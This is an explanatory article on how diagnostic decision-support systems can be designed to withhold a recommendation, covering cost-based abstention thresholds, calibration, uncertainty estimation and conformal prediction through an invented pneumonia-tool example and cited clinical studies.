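# Algorithmic silence: how diagnostic decision-support systems can withhold a recommendation by design

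## What it means for a diagnostic system to withhold an answer by design

A diagnostic decision-support system is software that takes in facts about a patient (symptoms, blood results, an X-ray) and gives a clinician an estimate of what is wrong. Most of these systems return an estimate for every patient, but some are designed to follow a rule that withholds it in certain cases. Researchers call this abstention. "Algorithmic silence" describes abstention as the clinician experiences it, but is not an established clinical term.

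The idea of withholding an answer by design is older than medical AI and has several names. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, credit Chow's 1970 work with the classifier that has a "reject option", meaning that it may return no label when its uncertainty is high. They cite El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work for "selective prediction", the machine-learning term for answering some cases and abstaining on the rest. They treat "deferral" as another synonym, but in a hospital, where somebody has to take over the case, it is more useful to define deferral narrowly as abstention that passes the case to a named person or service. Medical informatics also uses the term "ML suppression", which *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) applies to the selective "silencing" of predictions that are likely to be unreliable.

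Suppose a hospital uses a tool that estimates the probability of pneumonia in adults who are short of breath. One such patient, a woman of 67, arrives in the emergency department. When the doctor opens her record, the space where the tool usually displays a percentage is empty. The doctor should conclude almost nothing from this until she knows why, because an abstention by the tool is only one of several possible causes.

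### Five things that look like abstention

The most dangerous mistake is to read a withheld answer as a negative result. A negative result gives the doctor a figure to weigh, such as 3%. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's range of scores into three. Above a high cutoff, enough patients have the disease for a clinician to rule it in. Below a low cutoff, enough patients are free of it to rule it out. Scores between the cutoffs meet neither standard, and a human must review those cases. Under this scheme, a negative result comes from the bottom of the range, while an abstention comes from the middle, where the disease has not been ruled out. A doctor who takes an abstention as reassurance and withholds antibiotics is treating an unknown risk as a low one.

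A screen can also be empty because an alert did not fire. *What does it mean to provide decision support* separates alert systems, which send clinicians a message when an emergency occurs, from diagnostic decision-support systems. An alert system shows nothing for most patients, which means that they did not meet its criterion. An empty screen has no such default meaning in a diagnostic tool that normally shows a percentage for everyone. A product that combines the two can make silence ambiguous. Suppose the invented pneumonia tool sounded an alarm above 60% and also abstained, without a message, on patients with unusual X-rays. Clinicians could not then tell whether a silent tool had scored a patient at 60% or below or had not assessed the patient.

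When a technical fault stops the system from giving a score, such as a lost laboratory feed or a stopped server, no rule has withheld it. The difference between a fault and abstention can be small. The invented tool abstains if it checks for a chest X-ray, finds none and withholds the score, but it has failed if it crashes because the X-ray is missing. The doctor goes on without a score either way, but a fault also needs an engineer and may affect every patient in the department. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, want hospitals to settle their downtime procedures in advance.

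A refusal on policy grounds depends on the kind of request, not on the quality of the answer. A chatbot whose developers bar it from stating lethal doses will decline even when its answer would be correct. The literature does not always distinguish this from abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "abstention" for withholding advice that is highly uncertain, lacks evidence, or may harm the recipient or others. The distinction is worth keeping in diagnosis because a policy refusal would be the same for any patient, whereas the abstention in the invented example depends on this woman and her data.

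A hospital may run a new tool in a silent trial before letting staff see its output. The software scores every patient, and researchers store the scores and later compare them with the diagnoses, but nobody on the ward sees the scores. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list such a "silent test" among the occasions for reviewing how a model behaves. The system answers every case, but people hide all the answers, good and bad, so that an unproven tool cannot affect care.

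### The conditions for an answer

An abstaining system needs a rule. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) writes out the simplest form, for scientific reasoning and not for medicine. The system computes a confidence score for the case and compares it with an abstention threshold, τ:

```
confidence ≥ τ  →  give the answer
confidence < τ  →  give no answer
```

Developers can adjust the confidence threshold τ without retraining the model. But sufficient confidence is not enough for a clinical tool to give an answer. The context should also be valid, and the potential harm from an error should be acceptable.

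The conditions on confidence, context and harm can fail separately. If the hypothetical tool puts the probability of pneumonia at 52%, confidence is too low, since either conclusion would be wrong about half the time. If the patient has only one lung and the training data included nobody like her, the problem is context. The model may still return 96%, but its accuracy for patients like her is unknown. Missing facts can also make the context inadequate. *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), a physician's opinion piece on KevinMD, points out that examination questions usually include the necessary facts, while real patients often come without the most important one. The harm from a mistake also varies between patients. A score of 6% might be a fair reason to withhold antibiotics from most breathless adults but a poor one for a patient in the middle of chemotherapy, for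 whom untreated pneumonia is far more dangerous. This condition is linked to confidence because the harm a mistake would do determines how much confidence is enough, and a formula can convert that harm into a confidence threshold.

The invented patient's case goes through five steps. First, the software receives her age, temperature, oxygen level, blood results and X-ray. Second, it checks whether the required data are present, whether she resembles the patients on whom the developers tested the model, and how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Third, it determines whether to show or withhold the score. Fourth, it displays a message informing the doctor of the result. Finally, the doctor examines her again, orders a scan or starts treatment.

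Most technical research concerns the checks and the decision, but the message also matters, because two hospitals could run the same rule and give their staff quite different experiences of it. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore separate the abstention policy, which determines when and for which cases the system withholds advice, from the "regime" that users meet, which includes what the system's owners have told them about the policy. Their experiment concerned personal finance, but the distinction also applies to diagnostic systems. In the clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the screen displayed "the model defers to you". This wording indicates that the system has not malfunctioned and that the clinician now has to decide, but it does not explain why the model deferred.

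In the same experiment, the model produced separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways), and the display could withhold any of them individually. A doctor might therefore see two scores and a message in place of the third. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that knowing a prediction exists but is hidden is different from having no AI at all, and in their results clinicians behaved differently in the two situations.

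### Why hide a prediction

Evidence suggests that people are poor at disregarding bad numbers from a machine. They show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. This weakens the argument that a hospital might as well show a doctor a bad number, perhaps with an explanation, and let her judge it.

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused it. For some cases they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for three they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example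 to give a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the chest X-ray to mark the areas that had driven the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations should have exposed the bias, since the heatmaps highlighted bone density and other signs of age instead of the lungs. But they helped little, and accuracy still fell by about nine points with explanations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. In one X-ray reproduced by the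 University of Michigan, the highlighted areas are plainly outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the accurate one. On those figures, if a tool without explanations went wrong in this way for more than about one patient in five, clinicians would be less accurate with it than without it. This estimate is rough, because the researchers deliberately made the bias crude and the participants judged cases on a screen, with no patient to go back and examine. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that clinicians will filter out bad predictions if they see the reasoning.

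A confidence score is a weaker basis for withholding predictions than it first appears. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 can give each diagnosis a very high score, and a threshold on confidence alone would let those predictions through. Withholding protects clinicians only to the extent that it catches unreliable predictions, so the system needs some other check. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* explores an auditing process that identifies predictions likely to be unreliable. The background concern is that models can be less accurate for certain groups of patients.

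Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven physicians in Belgium in late 2025 for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One radiologist told them, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, but they trusted its output least in those cases. Eleven interviews, four of them with physicians who had never used AI in practice, do not establish how many products on the market can abstain. The testimony does fit an older recommendation in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) that a system with low confidence should "fail-safe" and make no prediction either way. The term comes from engineering, where a fail-safe device enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, as a train's brakes lock when they lose air pressure.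 Withholding a prediction is harmless only if a competent person then makes the diagnosis and does not misread the missing output.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Calibration, one of three quantities that describe how such a system performs, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the invented tool is well calibrated and gives 200 patients a 30% probability of pneumonia over a winter, about 60 of them will turn out to have it. Treating all 200 as "pneumonia unlikely" would therefore be wrong about 30% of the time. Calibration matters for abstention because it lets the hospital know the error rate of a score threshold in advance. Calibration alone does not make a tool useful, since software that gave every patient the department's average rate of pneumonia would be well calibrated overall without helping anyone.

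Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. If the invented tool assesses 1,000 breathless adults, labels 800 of them "likely" or "unlikely" to have pneumonia, and abstains on the other 200, its coverage is 80%. If 40 of the 800 labels are wrong, its selective risk is 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a tool could have a selective risk of zero by answering only one easy case correctly.

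A program with higher overall accuracy can still give answers for fewer patients when held to a strict standard. Kim and colleagues compared two mammography programs, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a program scores a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it. One program reached 0.928 and the other 0.882. When Kim and colleagues required that no ruled-out patient have cancer, the program with the lower area under the curve could rule out 29.0% of the patients, and the other only 16.7%.

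If the hospital raises the threshold on the invented pneumonia tool so that it answers for 500 of the 1,000 patients and gets 10 wrong, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 2%. The tool makes 30 fewer errors, and the doctors receive 300 more patients without a score. For 270 of those patients, the withheld answer would have been correct. Withholding a correct answer that would also have been useful is over-abstention. Whether avoiding 30 errors justifies it depends on how a wrong answer affects a patient and what else the doctors could have done with the time they spend on these 300 patients.

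## When withholding an answer costs less than giving one

Counting errors gives a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics equal weight. To decide when a tool should abstain, a hospital has to assign a cost to each mistake and to abstaining, then choose the option with the lowest expected cost for each patient. The costs can be in money, days of illness or any other unit, as long as all three use the same one, because only their ratios affect the decision.

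### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. (Estimating p well is a separate problem.) C_FN is the cost of a false negative, which tells the doctor that a sick patient is clear. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, or false alarm, and C_A is the cost of abstaining. Correct answers cost nothing. The answer "no disease" is wrong with probability p, and the answer "disease" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected costs are:

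```
answer "no disease"    p × C_FN
answer "disease"       (1 − p) × C_FP
abstain                C_A
```

Abstaining costs less than "no disease" when p is above C_A/C_FN. It costs less than "disease" when p is below 1 − C_A/C_FP. The tool should therefore abstain inside this band:

```
C_A / C_FN  <  p  <  1 − C_A / C_FP
```

Suppose that for the invented pneumonia tool a missed case costs 20, a false alarm costs 2 and an abstention costs 1. The abstention band then runs from a 5% to a 50% probability of pneumonia. For a patient at 30%, "no pneumonia" has an expected cost of 6 and "pneumonia" 1.4, so the tool should abstain at a cost of 1. For patients at 52%, "pneumonia" would be wrong almost half the time, but the tool should still give that answer because its expected cost is 0.96, slightly less than the cost of abstaining.

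Some sets of costs leave no band at all. The lower limit is below the upper one only if:

```
C_A  <  (C_FN × C_FP) / (C_FN + C_FP)
```

In the example, the right-hand side is 40/22, or about 1.82. A tool that had to answer every case would switch from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" at a probability of 9.1%, where both answers have an expected cost of 1.82. At any other probability, the better answer has a lower expected cost, so abstaining would never be the best choice if it cost more than 1.82.

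The best-known version of this rule comes from Chow (1957), who assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings by machines that read printed characters. In its familiar form, Chow's rule gives both kinds of error the same cost. If each error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the abstention band runs from c to 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for two classes. With c at 0.2, the system abstains when the probability is between 20% and 80%. With c above 0.5, it never abstains, because even a coin toss has a lower expected cost. Equal error costs are a fair assumption for misread letters but a poor one for most diagnoses.

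Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, assigned separate costs to missed cases and false alarms, and a value to correct answers, which a system forgoes when it abstains. He tried seven sets of costs on a public dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, keeping the cost of abstaining at 12.5. In the four sets that put a missed case at 50 and a false alarm at 25, the classifier never abstained. When both error costs were doubled and correct answers had their lowest value, it abstained on scores from 0.20 to 0.25. When the error costs were 400 and 200, it abstained on scores from 0.10 to 0.90, which covered 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without it. Depending on the costs, the same model can therefore abstain on none of the cases in a dataset or on most of them.

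### A thousand patients

Suppose a new group of 1,000 breathless adults includes 200 with pneumonia. The hypothetical tool answers for 800 of the adults, missing 15 pneumonias and raising 35 false alarms. At 20 per missed pneumonia and 2 per false alarm, these errors cost 15 × 20 + 35 × 2 = 370. The tool abstains on the other 200 adults, of whom 60 have pneumonia. Each abstention costs 1, which brings the total to 570.

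If the tool had to answer, it could flag all 200 as pneumonia, which would add 140 false alarms and bring the total to 650. Calling all 200 clear would add 60 missed cases and bring the total to 1,570. Counting errors would rank these two policies the wrong way round, because flagging all 200 produces 190 errors overall and clearing them produces only 110.

Flagging is thus the policy that abstention has to beat. It costs 280 for the 200 patients, or 1.4 each, so abstention is worthwhile only while it costs less than 1.4 a patient. (A more careful tool would flag most of the 200 but clear those below 9.1%, which would lower the break-even point a little further.)

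The figure of 1 for an abstention has so far hidden what happens to the patient afterwards. Suppose 0.15 of it pays for the review itself, meaning the clinician's time and the delay. The remaining 0.85 is the expected cost of the clinician's own mistakes. Among the 200 patients, clinicians miss 5 pneumonias and treat 35 people who do not have it, which costs 170, or 0.85 a patient. The full comparison, with the clinicians' errors included, looks like this:

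| Policy for the 200 uncertain patients | Missed pneumonias, all 1,000 | False alarms, all 1,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain, and clinicians decide | 20 | 70 | 570 |
| Flag all as pneumonia | 15 | 175 | 650 |
| Call all clear | 75 | 35 | 1,570 |

Abstention misses five more pneumonias than flagging, but it has a lower overall cost because clinicians spare 105 people unnecessary treatment. This advantage is fragile. If clinicians missed nine of the 60 pneumonias instead of five, abstaining would cost 1.4 per patient, the same as flagging. The advantage would also disappear if a short-staffed night shift raised the cost of review from 0.15 to 0.55. The benefit of abstention therefore depends on the review that follows, and a hospital cannot assume that clinicians will make the same errors after an abstention message as they would without the tool.

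Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, also calculate the cost of deferral as a review cost plus the reviewer's error rate multiplied by the cost of the error. They report that deferral saved money in their tests only when reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases. Their formula is more useful than the reported savings, and the 18% figure should be treated with caution, because the paper's cost figures are inconsistent. It gives the average cost of the standard cost-based threshold as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another.

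A single error rate can also mislead. The invented clinicians are wrong about 40 of 200 patients, or 20%. If they erred at the same rate on sick and healthy patients, they would miss 12 pneumonias and raise 28 false alarms, and an abstention would cost 1.63, more than flagging. The clinicians are worth consulting because most of their mistakes are false alarms, which cost less than missed pneumonias.

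### Testing in the middle band

Doctors were using a middle band of probability long before they had software that abstains. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can treat, test first, or do neither. Below the "testing threshold" she should do neither, and above the "test-treatment threshold" she should treat without testing. She should test only between the two, because elsewhere the result could not change what she ought to do.

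The limits depend on how accurate the test is. Let Se be the share of sick patients whom the test detects and Sp the share of healthy patients whom it clears. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive both limits from the value of each outcome. With the cost symbols used above, the limits are:

```
testing threshold
    (1 − Sp) × C_FP / [(1 − Sp) × C_FP + Se × C_FN]

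test-treatment threshold
    Sp × C_FP / [Sp × C_FP + (1 − Se) × C_FN]
```

The clinician's review of an abstained case can take the place of the test. In the invented hospital, clinicians detect 55 of the 60 pneumonias (92%) and clear 105 of the 140 other patients (75%). The formulas then give a band from 2.7% to 47%, but they leave out the cost of the test. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing for a patient barely above the testing threshold. Adding the review cost of 0.15 narrows the band to between 3.5% and 43%.

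This differs from the earlier band of 5% to 50% because the flat cost of 1 was an average over the 200 patients. If the clinicians' error rates hold across the band, handing over a patient costs about 0.71 at 5% and about 1.23 at 50%, since more patients at 50% have pneumonia that a clinician could miss. A hospital that has measured its clinicians' errors can set better limits than one that assigns every abstention the same cost.

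Even these limits may be too tight. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard derivation recommends too little testing because it treats every test as either positive or negative, when many give a graded result. A clinician's opinion is also graded. She may suspect pneumonia without being ready to treat it, and can look again in two hours.

The analogy is imperfect because a test produces new information, while an abstention only passes the decision to someone else, who may have no more information than the software had. Referral is a closer parallel, and *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the threshold model to explain when primary care doctors refer patients. Like a referral, an abstention helps if the next person can examine the patient, order a scan or draw on experience that the software lacks.

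### Stricter limits for dangerous diseases

Safety thresholds are limits that a hospital sets for each disease according to the harm a mistake would do. Clinicians already think this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. A tool that scores both kinds of disease needs a low limit for ruling out malaria and a high limit for ruling in lung cancer.

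Separate limits also have a statistical justification. Real models always have some estimation error in their probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class does better.

The limits should also depend on the patient's condition. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that used clinicians' choices about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis to infer how probable tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. The threshold was 79.6% for stable inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain and 3.4% for unstable ones.

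Suppose the invented pneumonia tool scores a patient in the middle of chemotherapy, and the hospital raises the cost of missing her pneumonia from 20 to 100. If the cost of abstaining is still fixed at 1, the lower limit falls from 5% to 1%, so the tool requires much stronger evidence before it calls her clear. The upper limit stays at 50%, which is too high because a pneumonia that the clinician misses now costs 100 as well. With that cost included, and the clinicians' sensitivity still at 92% and specificity at 75%, the tool should abstain between about 0.7% and 14% and say "pneumonia" above 14%. A stricter standard for a dangerous but treatable disease therefore does not always mean more abstention, and a designer who widens the band in both directions will delay treatment for patients who need it.

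An absolute rule is one that no confidence score can override. Such a rule emerges as C_FN grows without bound, because the lower limit approaches zero and no score is low enough to clear the patient. The nearest clinical example is the unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain. In the HIV study, clinicians' choices implied a treatment threshold of 0% for these patients, meaning treatment at any probability. The equivalent in the pneumonia tool might be a rule never to show "pneumonia unlikely" for a patient on chemotherapy.

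Other absolute rules exist because p may be meaningless. A hospital might require the tool to abstain whenever the X-ray is missing or the patient is a child, even if the model returns 99%. The software has to apply these rules before it compares costs, because that comparison relies on p. Each rule also causes some over-abstention, so a tool with many of them can end up making recommendations for few patients.

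### Who sets the costs

The cost of a missed pneumonia is much harder to set in a real hospital than in an invented example, where one can simply write C_FN = 20. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, acknowledge that the cost of abstaining is difficult to state when its units differ from those of the cost of an error, as with a radiologist's time and a patient's death. They examine two methods that don't require stating the cost of abstaining. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many cases as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

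They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as an explicit cost. The system answers when the expected loss from answering is below some cutoff and abstains when it is above. A hospital that asks for a selective risk of 5% has therefore implicitly set a cost for abstaining. It still needs to weigh missed cases against false alarms, because a target set as a plain error rate counts them as equally bad.

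*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) studies a language-model system that requests tests one at a time and must decide when to stop and diagnose. The method searches for the lowest-cost policy that answers at least 70% of cases and keeps the error rate among them to at most 25%. On 367 emergency visits for abdominal pain, it answered 78.8% of cases with an error rate of 16.9%, compared with 30.8% when the language model chose when to stop and answered every case. The average cost of tests and reviews fell from 8.14 to 5.57 with each deferral priced at 10, but the saving disappeared at a price of 25. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory, because they had seen the evaluation data during development, and the policy met both targets in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of the development data.

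Any fixed threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. If a tool with no option to abstain switches its answer at a probability t, a missed case counts as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that a 5% threshold makes untreated disease 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* uses a "neutral" 50% threshold for a model of antibiotic resistance, but this also implies a ratio, because it weights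 the two errors equally.

The same calculation works for an abstention band with a flat cost. If the band runs from a to b, the implied ratio of C_FN to C_FP is (1 − b)/a. A band of 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10. A band of 10% to 90% gives a ratio of 1, so a developer who ships the pneumonia tool with that band is treating a missed pneumonia as no worse than a false alarm, perhaps without realizing it.

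Clinicians may not believe the ratio of harms that their treatment threshold implies. Across the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, clinicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, which implies that missing the disease is one to four times as bad as treating it unnecessarily. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at 2% to 3%, which implies that missing it is roughly 30 to 50 times as bad. In one Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, the average stated threshold was 52.5%, but the researchers calculated 2.8% from the same people's estimates of the harms, or 11.9% after including financial cost and regret. One explanation is that clinicians feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. Stating the ratio gives people a specific judgment to debate, though it does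 not settle which threshold is right.

The developer is badly placed to decide alone when the system should abstain, because the consequences of abstaining depend on who is available to take the case. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for treatment varies with how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits, and that there is no generally agreed method for determining it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, criticise the original threshold model for leaving out the decision-maker's values and reformulate it to include them. It would be sensible for the hospital to measure review time and clinicians' errors, and for clinicians and patients to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

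Hospital staff do not need to agree on one cost for a missed pneumonia. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns whether a donated kidney should follow the normal order of the waiting list, reports results for seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, with decision thresholds from 91% down to 10%. A hospital could test a range of costs for the pneumonia tool in the same way. If abstaining has a flat cost of 1 and staff cannot agree whether a missed pneumonia costs 10 or 40, the lower limit for abstention lies between 10% and 2.5%. The hospital can then count the patients whose scores fall in that range. If there are only a handful, the disagreement has little practical effect.

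## Checking how likely the answer is to be wrong

The cost rule assumes that p, the probability of disease, is known. A real tool has to estimate p, usually with a neural network, which learns from labelled examples by adjusting its many numerical weights. The network gives each possible diagnosis a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the tool displays as percentages. This conversion does not ensure that diagnoses shown at 90% are right 90% of the time.

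An abstention rule needs the model's percentages to be at the right level, so that a limit of 5% works as the hospital intended. It also needs the probability of the most likely diagnosis to be lower when the model is wrong than when it is right. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) compares two equally accurate models, one that stays highly confident when its diagnosis is wrong and one that becomes less confident. Only the second can help a hospital choose which cases to review.

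### Correcting an overconfident score

Large networks often assign too high a probability to their top answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer errors, and linked this to their greater size and to newer training techniques. A likely reason is that training rewards a network for raising its probability from 95% to 99% on an example it already labels correctly. A large network can reach probabilities near 100% on almost all its training images, and it then gives similar probabilities on images from new patients, where it is wrong more often.

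The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide all the raw scores, z, by one positive number, T, before applying softmax, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) sets out:

```
before    p = softmax(z)
after     p = softmax(z / T)
```

The chosen T is the value that makes the known diagnoses in a set of held-out cases most probable under the model. A T above 1 moves every probability towards an even split, and a T below 1 moves it further away. Suppose the invented pneumonia tool gives a man a 2.9% probability of pneumonia. That is below the 5% limit from the cost example, so the tool would show "no pneumonia". If the held-out cases give a T of 2, his probability becomes 14.7% and the tool abstains.

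*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. When there are only two possible answers, it also leaves patients in the same order of confidence, so a hospital that withholds the 200 least confident answers will withhold the same 200 before and after scaling. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* also criticizes the method because a uniform correction provides no information about the individual case.

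Adjusting confidence scores can improve their level without improving their order. In a study of 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used a close relative of temperature scaling that fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class. They fitted it on 200 images at a time. The average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy fell from 2.9 to 1.4 percentage points, but the scores were no better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

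Temperature scaling corrects every probability with the same single number, which may also be too crude. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 25-second pulse recordings from the wrist. For one network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration gap only from 7.1 to 6.8 points. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the held-out cases, reduced it to 4.8 points, but accuracy on the recordings with atrial fibrillation fell from 54% to 36%, apparently because the correction moved many of their probabilities below the 50% cutoff. A hospital that corrects its probabilities should therefore set its cutoffs according to the consequences of each kind of error rather than leave them at 50%.

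Any such correction depends on the held-out cases resembling future patients. When Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid system unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, the calibration gap rose to 19 points.

### Disagreement between networks

A single network produces one probability, which depends partly on chance in training. To measure this effect, developers can build a deep ensemble by training several copies of the network from different random starting weights and comparing their outputs. The average output serves as the estimate of p, and the spread serves as a separate score for deciding whether to abstain. The drawback is that running five copies takes about five times as much computation as running one.

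Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. If they leave it on and put the same X-ray through the network 50 times, they get 50 slightly different probabilities.

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) applied this to diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. They developed their networks on 35,126 retinal photographs and tested them on another 53,576. They used the mean of the repeated passes as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty score. One image had a mean probability of disease of 36% and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and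 the network correctly labelled it healthy. Another had a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and the network wrongly labelled it diseased.

Withholding the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. The network's ordinary output, with dropout switched off, was much worse for choosing which predictions to withhold. For a network that had to detect even mild disease, using this output to withhold up to about 30% of cases gave worse results than withholding cases at random.

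The standard deviation measures spread directly. Another common score, mutual information, uses entropy, a measure of doubt that is zero at a probability of 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. With natural logarithms, the formulas for two possible answers are:

```
H(p)  =  −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

mutual information  =  H(average probability) − average of the copies' H(p)
```

Suppose five copies of the invented pneumonia network assess two patients. For a man with a faint shadow on his X-ray, all five give 50%. For a woman whose lungs have scars from old tuberculosis, the copies give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, and its entropy is 0.69. The man's mutual information is 0, because each copy's score also has an entropy of 0.69. The woman's is 0.18, because the entropies of her five scores average only 0.51. A rule based on the average probability would treat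 the patients alike, but a rule based on mutual information would withhold only the woman's score.

### Doubt from the model and doubt from the case

The invented woman's case shows epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that more training data could remove. Few patients in the training data had scarred lungs, so each copy of the network gave a different answer. The man's case shows aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the case as recorded. If half of all patients with such a shadow have pneumonia, a million more X-rays like his would only confirm the 50% figure.

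The man needs another test. Researchers call his kind of doubt irreducible, but that is true only given the facts the model already has, and a CT scan would add a new one. The woman's X-ray may already contain enough information for a radiologist who has seen many scarred lungs, so it would be sensible to ask one to read it first. More training data could help later patients like her but would come too late for her own diagnosis.

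Current methods do not reliably separate the two kinds of doubt, so an abstaining tool cannot reliably show the doctor which of these situations she faces. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared several methods on the same photographs of skin lesions, using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part attributed to the model. When the networks classified lesions as malignant or not, this part made up 39% of the total uncertainty with dropout sampling, 16% with a deep ensemble, and less than 3% with two other methods. Since the lesions were the same, most of this difference must come from the methods.

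MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures for deep learning*, tested the definition more directly. Their networks combined scans with clinical records to predict the results of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, such as difficulty swallowing or survival at two years. They retrained the networks on increasingly large groups of patients, which should have reduced epistemic uncertainty. Of the combinations they tried, only a deep ensemble that predicted dry mouth showed less uncertainty as the training data grew, and only on two of three measures. Mutual information was also erratic, because it is a small difference between two entropies and random variation in the sampled predictions can obscure it. On this evidence, a hospital should not let software choose between "order another test" and "ask a specialist" by splitting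 the uncertainty into two kinds.

### Conformal prediction

A temperature or a measure of disagreement still leaves the hospital to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from a chosen error rate. Its output is a set of possible diagnoses, and it works with any model that gives each diagnosis a score. The common version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Set aside n patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training. Suppose that n is 99 for the invented pneumonia tool.
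2. Give each of them a nonconformity score, which is high when the true diagnosis fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia whom the tool put at 90% scores 0.10, and one whom it put at 15% scores 0.85.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of sets that miss the true diagnosis. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.80.
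4. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Keep every diagnosis that scores 0.80 or less, which here means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.
5. Give an answer if the set holds exactly one diagnosis, and otherwise abstain.
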